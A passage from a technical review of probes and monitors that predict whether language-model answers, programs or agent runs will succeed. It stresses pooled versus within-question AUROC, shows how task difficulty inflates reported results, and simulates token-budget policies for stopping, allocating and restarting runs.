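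The text contained the same information. A simple classifier based on which words appeared in the prompt and the first 48 tokens ranked 75% of the held-out pairs correctly. DeBERTa, a small language model that Kirin trained on the same text, ranked 72% correctly. So the probe did about as well as classifiers with no access to the hidden states.

Claim 3 doesn't require the information to be private. A monitoring system could use the probe whether or not the text contains the same clues. But when people say that a model knows it is wrong, they often mean it has something like the privileged access that psychologists looked for in students. Showing this would require predicting errors from the hidden states better than a good reader can from the text.

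The comparison depends heavily on the choice of reader. On the first set, DeBERTa had a pooled AUROC of 0.770, slightly above the probe's 0.758. Another trained reader, based on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, reached only 0.552. If Kirin had tried only the second reader, the hidden states would have appeared to contain a lot of information that the text didn't. The one hint of an advantage for the hidden states was that the probe's AUROC within questions on the first set was about 0.10 higher than DeBERTa's when Kirin scored all the pairs. The difference was not clear on the held-out pairs alone, and the two were level on the second set.

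The result is also hard to generalise. The probe correctly ranked 57% of 102 pairs on a sibling of the model (interval 46% to 67%) and 53% of 253 pairs on grade-school mathematics problems (interval 45% to 61%). Both results are consistent with chance, but also with a modest effect. The positive evidence so far comes from one model and one kind of artificial puzzle, in a single-author preprint.

### Finished programs

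Code is a good test for probes because running a program usually shows whether it works. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) sampled ten programs per problem from each of two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. The problems came from programming competitions, and the models wrote solutions in Python, C++ and Java. They trained probes to predict whether a program would pass its tests from the hidden states at three positions: the end of the problem, before the model had written any code; the end of the program; and the end of a separate prompt in which they asked the model whether the program was correct.

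| Model | Position of the probe | Pooled AUROC | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | End of the problem | 0.891 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-Coder | End of the program | 0.895 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-Coder | End of the judging prompt | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| gpt-oss | End of the problem | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| gpt-oss | End of the program | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| gpt-oss | End of the judging prompt | 0.851 | 0.772 |

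For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem has a pooled AUROC of 0.891, compared with 0.895 for a probe given code. Without the first figure, a researcher might take the second as evidence that the model can check its own programs.

A probe at the end of the problem can't distinguish between programs, so its small departures from 0.5 probably come from numerical differences between runs. These departures are a reason to be cautious about the 0.553 for the judging prompt, but the 0.620 at the end of the program is more convincing.

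The gpt-oss results are much stronger. An AUROC of 0.781 means that the probe usually scores a working program above a failing one. But when Campos and colleagues trained the probe on programs in one language and tested it on another, the AUROC fell to 0.623, so much of what it had learned was apparently specific to the language. For Qwen3-Coder, the cross-language AUROC was 0.627, about the same as before.

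For Qwen3-Coder, P(True) did as well as the probes under the change of language, with a within-question AUROC of 0.629, and it needed no training. P(True) here is the probability of "Yes" when the model was asked whether a program was correct. The study also didn't test how well another model could judge the programs from the code alone, so the probes may have relied on flaws that such a model could detect.

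### Facts that the model never states

Hidden states seem to contain more information than the output when the question is about a fact. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if the model had never produced it, which happened on 64% of questions. For each question, they paired right answers with wrong ones and computed the share of pairs in which the right answer had the higher score.

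One of their examples is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. There were six distinct answers to rank, two of them right ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong, which makes eight pairs:

| Signal | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Response probability, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 |
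| Response probability | 3 of 8 |
| P(True) | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | 8 of 8 |

The probe was better than every output signal for all three models and all four question types. On average, it ordered 40% more pairs correctly than the best output signal did. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

Response probability was bound to rank the added answers near the bottom, since the model had never produced them. P(True) is a fairer comparison, and it was consistently the best of the output signals. The scoring rule may lower its score slightly because ties get no credit. In the Volvo example, P(True) was 0.98 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". Giving that tie half credit would raise its score to 5.5.

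Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe mostly on questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one sampled at a high temperature. The probe could have learned from this to give the highest score to whichever answer the model assigned the highest probability. But then it would have given low scores to correct answers that the model never produced. On 9% of questions it ranked such an answer above every wrong one, which makes this explanation less likely. Without these added correct answers, a within-question comparison would have left out the 56% of questions on which all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong.

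Unlike the within-question AUROC in the other studies, this measure counts each distinct answer once, so an answer that appears 700 times in 1,000 attempts has the same weight as one that appears once. It therefore describes how well a signal ranks possible answers, which can be very different from how well the signal ranks a model's typical attempts. As with any test that uses supplied answers, a high score shows that the model can recognise a fact, but not that it noticed an error in its own work.

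Using the probe to choose among the model's own answers improved accuracy only modestly. Taking the answer with the highest probe score out of 1,000 gave an average accuracy of 23.7%, compared with 22.0% for the most common answer and 21.2% for greedy decoding. At least one sampled answer was right on 44.3% of the questions, so the highest-scoring answer was often wrong even when a right one was available. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates for questions where the model had never produced it.

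### Early and late in an attempt

The studies probe hidden states at very different points, from the fourth token to the end of the answer. Their results disagree less than they seem to, because the hidden state at the fourth token may contain little for a probe to detect.

Suppose a model solves a problem in half of its attempts. After four tokens, the attempts are nearly identical, and each still has a 50% chance of success. No probe could have a within-question AUROC above 0.5 at this point, even if the hidden states encoded that chance perfectly. After 500 tokens, half the attempts use an approach that works 80% of the time, and the other half use one that works 20% of the time. A probe that distinguishes the two approaches can now reach 0.80. By the end, each attempt contains a right or wrong answer, and a perfect probe could reach 1.

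The outcome depends partly on tokens that the model hasn't sampled yet, so an AUROC near 0.5 early in an attempt isn't evidence that the model lacks self-knowledge. In reasoning models, the logit gap likewise carried no information about the attempt in the first 1,000 tokens and some in the last 1,000. The main exceptions are attempts that differ from the start, such as those where the model skips the reasoning.

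A probe has more to read late in an attempt, but it is harder to tell what it has detected. It may respond to a mistake, to the length of the solution, or to a sentence in which the model expresses doubt. Even the claim that a probe works before the model gives its answer needs checking. In an earlier version of the logic study, the probe read everything up to the line labelled as the final answer. Kirin later found that 56% of the attempts he checked had already stated the correct conclusion before that line.

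Reasoning models often reach an answer, question it and try again, so a probe can be tested on several answers from a single attempt. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the reasoning of six open models at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used another model to find and grade the intermediate answer in each part. They trained a probe to predict whether the answer was correct from the hidden state at the end of the part. On one set of mathematics problems, the probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B had an AUROC of 0.84.

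For the same model, the probe's predictions improved as the model got closer to its answer. Its accuracy was 65% when it read the hidden states a tenth of the way through a part, 69% halfway through, 74% near the end and 79% at its best. But about 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "right" would be nearly as accurate as the probe at its best. The AUROC is more informative, but it pools answers from different problems, so difficulty could again account for much of it.

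*It's the Problem, Not the Path* predicts that a question-only baseline and a within-question comparison would greatly reduce these AUROCs. Nobody has tested that prediction on these data, and it may be wrong, because a probe at this position has an actual answer to assess. A fair test would also have to control for the order of the answers. If models tend to replace wrong answers with right ones, any signal that rises during an attempt will tend to rank right answers above wrong ones, even if it tracks only how far the attempt has progressed.

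### Readable information and used information

Zhang and colleagues also used their probe to stop the model early. Stopping at the first intermediate answer with a probe score above 0.85 reduced the number of tokens by 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. They concluded that reasoning models contain information about whether their answers are right but do not use it.

The savings are real, but they don't establish that conclusion. The baseline stopped after the same number of intermediate answers on every problem, so it couldn't adapt to difficulty. A probe that recognises easy problems can stop sooner on them. The model may also use the information for something else, such as choosing which of its answers to give at the end.

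A probe's success shows only that a classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples can extract the information from the hidden states. The model's later layers may not perform a similar calculation. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to alter that information in the hidden states and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, using a small model they had trained on a single number puzzle. The model checked its own answers as it worked, and disabling as few as three attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, could stop it from checking. This is evidence that the model relied on those heads to check its answers, at least on that puzzle. The experiment in which Kumaran and colleagues changed how often a model abstained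 is similar evidence about confidence.

Kirin's attempts to intervene were less successful. He tried seven ways of choosing a direction to shift the looped model's hidden states, most of them based on probes or on the difference between right and wrong answers. The shifts changed what the model wrote, but none consistently made it more accurate. The model may still use the information, since the tests were small and the directions came from older probes rather than the one that worked within questions. Also, shifting a state towards those seen in successful attempts doesn't supply the missing step of a proof.

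Information that controls a model's judgement can also be a poor guide to whether the judgement is right. Campos and colleagues looked for a small part of the hidden state that determined whether a model called a program correct. When they copied this part from one program's hidden state into another's, the verdict came with it 91 to 95% of the time in some layers of gpt-oss. But a probe on the same part predicted whether the verdict was right with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58 on programs in a new language, no better than a probe on a random part of the same size.

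## Repeated attempts: agents, and the decisions confidence is used for

An agent can use hundreds of thousands of tokens on a task before anyone finds out whether it succeeded. A monitor that recognised failing runs early could save many of those tokens, and several groups report that theirs can. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, predicted failure from the sequence of an agent's actions with an AUROC of up to 0.94. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that probes on hidden states can predict failure from the first round of interaction, and that stopping the flagged runs cut generated tokens by up to 60% when the target was to keep 90% of successful runs.

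Neither figure shows whether a monitor can distinguish a failing run from a successful run of the same task. Mohsen EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues tested this in the preprint *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, using public records of agents that attempted the same tasks several times.

### Four collections of runs

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Mixed |
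|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | Three Llama 3 models | 22.0% |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 27.6% |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 models | 21.9% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 10,000 | 500 | Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B | 40.6% and 34.8% |

The last column is the share of model-task combinations with at least one success and one failure. Three of the collections contain programming tasks, and LiveClawBench covers ten domains.

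More than 99.93% of right-wrong pairs came from different combinations of model and task. This is why the difficulty-only score mentioned earlier could have a pooled AUROC of 0.945 on the SWE-agent runs but be at chance within tasks. In LiveClawBench, a pair can differ in model as well as task, but the task mattered much more. A predictor using only the task's domain and difficulty rating scored 0.826, compared with 0.568 for one using only the model's identity.

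LiveClawBench also shows how little a monitor may add to past results. Predicting failure from the model's failure rate in its other runs of the same task gave a pooled AUROC of 0.894, within the range of 0.85 to 0.94 often reported for published monitors. Features of the complete current run gave 0.726, and combining them with the failure rate raised the AUROC only to 0.923.

### What the early part of a run reveals

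EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues trained predictors on what an agent had done so far, including the length of its messages, the errors it met, how often it repeated itself and which words appeared. They tested the predictors on tasks that were not in the training data. On the SWE-agent runs, the results were:

| Turns read | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
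| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Fewer than half the runs lasted more than twenty turns, so the last row describes a different group of runs from the first. The rise over the first ten turns does not come from this difference, because it also appears when the group is held fixed. Among the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

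On SWE-rebench, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from two turns to twenty, while pooled AUROC was about 0.67. The difference may be partly because stronger models fail in less obvious ways. A weak agent might repeat a broken command, while a strong one writes a sensible patch that fails a hidden test. Among the Llama models, within-task AUROC after ten turns was 0.636 for the smallest and 0.569 for the largest. It also tended to be lower for the more capable of the 17 models in LiveClawBench (correlation −0.66). The LiveClawBench figures for individual models are rough because it has only 1,000 same-task pairs, or about 60 per model.

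Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, found the same weak early signal in 147,002 runs of coding agents. Their study isn't fully independent of the one above, because the two share an author and the SWE-rebench runs, but it adds three other combinations of model and agent software. After 20,000 tokens, within-task AUROC was 0.49 to 0.50 in all four combinations. They also trained a small language model on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, so that it couldn't improve by learning which tasks were difficult. It scored 0.50, with an interval of 0.48 to 0.51.

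By that point, 88% of the SWE-rebench runs had executed a test, but only 33% had edited any code, so most runs probably had no patch to judge yet. Within-task AUROC rose to 0.54 after 40,000 tokens and 0.56 after 60,000, when only 23% of runs were still going. The researchers also scored finished runs by how much of the correct fix the agent's edits overlapped. Even this measure, which requires knowing the correct fix, had a within-task AUROC of only 0.62.

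### Published monitors and hidden states

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the monitor by Cho and colleagues to check whether better monitors would detect a stronger signal. On complete SWE-agent runs, their version had a pooled AUROC of 0.806, close to the published 0.799. After one turn, its AUROC was 0.565 pooled and 0.507 within tasks.

They also tested the released version of the monitor from *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026). On SWE-rebench, the monitor's pooled AUROC reached 0.72 before the agent had done anything, when its within-task AUROC was necessarily 0.5. After up to five steps, the within-task AUROC was still between 0.45 and 0.52. At the end of the runs, it remained below 0.58, while the pooled AUROC reached 0.77.

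Despite these results, EarlyEval can still do its job, which is to make benchmarks cheaper to run. Shi and colleagues reported that it removed 13 to 26% of agents' steps and changed their success rates by only one or two percentage points on average. Recognising hard tasks helps with this. But the monitor might stop a new agent that would have solved a task earlier agents usually failed.

Probes on hidden states did no better over the first ten turns. Their within-task AUROC averaged 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B, and only one probe setting was significantly above chance. But the hidden states showed which software repository the agent was working on, sometimes perfectly, so a probe could learn which repositories have hard tasks. The researchers tested only linear probes on four layers of two models. Their results don't rule out a stronger signal in the shopping and crafting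 tasks that *Doomed from the Start* used.

### Learning from earlier runs of the same task

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) found a much stronger signal. They tested three models on customer-service, function-calling and medical tasks, and kept only tasks that had both successes and failures among ten trial runs. They turned each action and each response from the environment into a vector, then trained simple classifiers on about 33 labelled runs of a single task. On other complete runs of the same task, the best classifier for each model and benchmark had an average AUROC between 0.77 and 0.95.

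Difficulty can't explain these results, since every comparison is between runs of the same task. But a classifier that has seen labelled runs of a task may just learn how a correct solution to that task ends, for example that successful runs end by refunding an order and failed ones end by cancelling it. This would be useful for checking finished work, but it wouldn't help an agent with a task that nobody has attempted.

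Gill and colleagues also trained a network to predict whether unfinished runs would succeed by comparing them with a few labelled successes and failures. With a strict threshold, it stopped 45% of customer-service runs early and predicted the outcome correctly in 84% of those, saving 20% of all steps. It stopped 37% of function-calling runs with 90% accuracy. On the medical tasks, its predictions were near chance. These accuracies combine runs of different tasks, so differences in pass rate between tasks could account for part of the accuracy.

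### Spending a fixed budget

A weak signal could still be useful if stopping runs saved enough tokens. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues therefore used the recorded runs to simulate an agent trying to solve as many tasks as possible with a fixed token budget:

1. Choose a task that the agent hasn't solved.
2. Draw one of its recorded runs of that task at random and subtract the run's cost from the budget.
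3. If the run succeeded, count the task as solved and remove it.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

The simplest policy attempts the tasks in turn. An allocation policy prioritises tasks with a high estimated chance of success per token. It bases its initial estimates on another model's results and updates them after each attempt. A stopping policy ends runs after five turns if they look likely to fail, so they use no more tokens.

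With a budget of two million tokens, allocation solved 162 of the 500 tasks for Qwen3.6-35B, compared with 53 for taking tasks in turn. A policy given each task's true success rate solved 173. These results are somewhat optimistic, because the allocation policy was given each task's average token use from the complete records. Starting with another model's results can also reduce the number of tasks solved. On SWE-rebench, allocation solved 46.1 tasks with those results and 52.5 without them.

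The researchers compared allocation with stopping on 250 tasks for Laguna-XS.2. Stopping alone solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than allocation, depending on the budget, and did no better than taking tasks in turn. Adding the monitor to the allocation policy lowered the total by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks, but all the intervals included zero.

They then replaced the monitor with artificial scores whose within-task AUROC they could control. Adding stopping to allocation began to help at an AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens and about 0.93 with five million. When the errors were concentrated on harder tasks, the AUROC needed rose to between 0.90 and 1.00. The real early monitors had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55. On SWE-rebench, even perfect scores didn't help at budgets between two and ten million tokens, though they did at 25 million.

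### How far the threshold applies

The requirement is high partly because allocation has already avoided many of the runs worth stopping. To see why this matters, suppose that each run of a task succeeds with probability *p* and costs the same, and that the agent retries until it succeeds. A monitor checks each run after a share *b* of its cost, stopping a share *s* of failing runs and a share *f* of successful ones. Stopping lowers the expected cost of solving the task if

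$$\frac{s}{f} > \frac{1-(1-b)p}{(1-b)(1-p)}$$

If the check comes a fifth of the way through a run, the ratio must exceed 1.3 for a task with a 20% success rate and 2.25 for one with an 80% success rate. The easier task needs a higher ratio because most of its runs would succeed, so the monitor has fewer failing runs to stop and more chances to stop a successful one by mistake.

A monitor that stops 25% of failing runs and 15% of successful ones has a ratio of 1.67, but an AUROC of just 0.55 if its only output is "stop" or "continue". It reduces the tokens needed to solve the harder task by 4% and increases the tokens needed to solve the easier one by about 2%. An allocation policy with a small budget mostly attempts easy tasks, which probably explains why the required AUROC was higher with a budget of five million tokens than with ten million.

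The AUROC range of 0.84 to 0.93 comes from simulations with one model, 250 programming tasks and a single check after five turns, so it isn't a general standard for monitors. The simulations assume that running the monitor costs nothing and that a failed run wastes only tokens. If a failed run could delete a customer's data, a much weaker monitor might be worth using. AUROC also summarises performance across all thresholds, but a stopping policy uses only one, so a monitor that reliably spots a few hopeless runs could save money even if it ranks the rest at random.

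### Restarting and saving money

Restarting a run on the same task is harder to justify. Srinivasan and colleagues simulated this with a limit of 75,000 tokens per task, including any restart, so a run stopped after 20,000 tokens left 55,000 for the new one. They compared a policy that restarted runs with low predicted success against one that restarted the same share of runs at random.

The predictions seemed to help, raising the share of tasks solved by up to 1.98 percentage points over random restarts. To find out why, the researchers split the gain in two. Let *D<sub>i</sub>* be how much more likely the first policy is than the random one to stop run *i*, and *v<sub>i</sub>* the change in the chance of success from restarting it. With *N* runs in total, *n<sub>t</sub>* of them still going on task *t*, and bars for averages within a task, the gain is

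$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_t n_t\,\bar D_t\,\bar v_t \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_t\sum_{i\in t}(D_i-\bar D_t)(v_i-\bar v_t)$$

The first term, which reflects which tasks the policy restarts, contributed 1.75 points. The second, which reflects which runs it picks within a task, contributed 0.24 points. Most of the gain therefore came from not restarting easier tasks.

Neither policy was worth using. In the same setting, letting every run continue solved 28.7% of tasks using an average of 68,100 tokens, while restarting runs with low predictions solved 20.7% using 69,900. Continuing was better in 216 of the 224 restart configurations tested. Seven others tied, and the remaining one raised the solve rate by less than 0.01 percentage points while using more tokens.

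Restarts may work better if the agent keeps its earlier work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a system that can pass a stopped run's edits to the next run. The system saved 14.6 to 20.4% of tokens when set to stop only 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. It ignored alarms during the first 20 steps and used intermediate test results, so it had more evidence than the monitors that failed early on.

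If the aim is to save money instead of solving more tasks, a weak monitor can be enough. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, measured the cost per solved task, with one run per task for each agent. If stopping avoids a share *g* of the original running cost, the monitor costs a share *m* and the policy loses a share *r* of successes, the cost per solved task falls when

$$g > m + r$$

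On one set of programming tasks for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, their small monitor cut this cost by 24% with an AUROC of only 0.614. It also stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded, which is more than many users would accept. A better but more expensive monitor can lose money. On another set of tasks, Claude Opus 5 monitored Claude Sonnet 4.6 with an AUROC of 0.747, but its checks cost 45% as much as the runs and saved only 16%.

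Stated confidence involves the same trade-off. In *BAGEN* (2026), agents stopped when they predicted they couldn't finish within their budget. This saved 28 to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs but lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

These savings don't require information about the individual run, since giving up on hard tasks that use many tokens also lowers the number of tokens used per solved task. But a monitor that detects only difficulty could make the same decision before the run starts, which would save the first 20,000 tokens.

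### Matching the measurement to the decision

| Decision | What the signal has to compare | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer | Answers to different questions | Pooled AUROC and accuracy at the chosen threshold |
| Routing questions to another model | Different questions | Ranking of questions by how much the other model would help |
| Allocating a budget | Different questions | Ranking of questions by pass rate, and total solved |
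| Choosing among answers | Attempts at the same question | Within-question AUROC and accuracy of the chosen answer |
| Weighting votes | Attempts at the same question | Improvement over a plain vote |
| Rewarding confident responses in training | Attempts at the same question | Within-question AUROC, reported separately for low pass rates |
| Stopping a run to try again | Runs of the same task | Within-task AUROC at a fixed point, and results compared with continuing |

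Routing requires knowing more than that a question is hard, because sending it to the more expensive model wastes money if both models always fail it. For budgets, the information can come from the task's description, as in Krsteski and Meyer. They estimate that their method uses a twenty-fifth as many tokens as running each task ten times, though its predictions were only moderately accurate.

The training row depends on the training method. In group-based reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces the attempts with above-average reward for the group. Suppose the reward is the model's confidence. If confidence is 0.4 on all sixteen attempts at a problem, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them, even if 0.4 reflects the problem's difficulty well. If confidence is higher on a common wrong answer than on the other answers,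 training reinforces the wrong answer.

Gill and colleagues used predictions to save computation in this kind of training. When their network was confident about how an attempt would end, they stopped the attempt and used the predicted outcome as its reward. One version cut training computation by 47%, and the resulting model solved 31.9% of test tasks, compared with 35.0% after ordinary training and 20.8% before training. The difference between the two trained models was within the variation across three training runs, but three runs are too few to show that stopping early does no harm.

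### Is pooled AUROC enough for declining to answer?

There is a good argument that within-question comparisons are irrelevant to declining to answer. Suppose half the questions a service receives are easy and half are hard, and its model gets 90% of the easy ones right and 10% of the hard ones. The model's confidence is always high on the easy questions and always low on the hard ones. By declining the hard questions, the service raises the accuracy of its answers from 50% to 90%. It answers each question only once, so it doesn't need a confidence score that separates right from wrong attempts at the same question. The score is very useful here even though its within-question AUROC is 0.5.

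Within-question AUROC would also be a poor substitute, because it can be perfect even if confidence is higher on hard questions than on easy ones. The service would then decline easy questions before hard ones.

Pooled AUROC is therefore the right measure only while the mix of questions stays the same. If users start answering the easy questions themselves and send only the hard ones, the service will decline everything, including the 10% it would have got right. If it receives new questions that look easy but have a 50% pass rate, it will answer them all and be wrong half the time. In both cases, a signal with information about the attempt could still separate some right answers from wrong ones.

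Liang and colleagues found a similar problem when they used the same stopping threshold on two benchmarks. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the monitor's AUROC was almost identical on both (0.622 and 0.614), but the monitor stopped 1% of successful runs on the first and 28% on the second. They suggest that successful runs on the second benchmark were longer, which gave the monitor more chances to stop them by mistake.

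Information about the attempt may not transfer either. One probe that Campos and colleagues trained on finished programs did much worse on a different programming language. A service that declines questions should therefore recheck its accuracy and the share of questions it answers whenever its users or their questions change. It can reweight its old results if only the proportions of easy and hard questions have changed, but it needs new labelled answers if the questions themselves are new.
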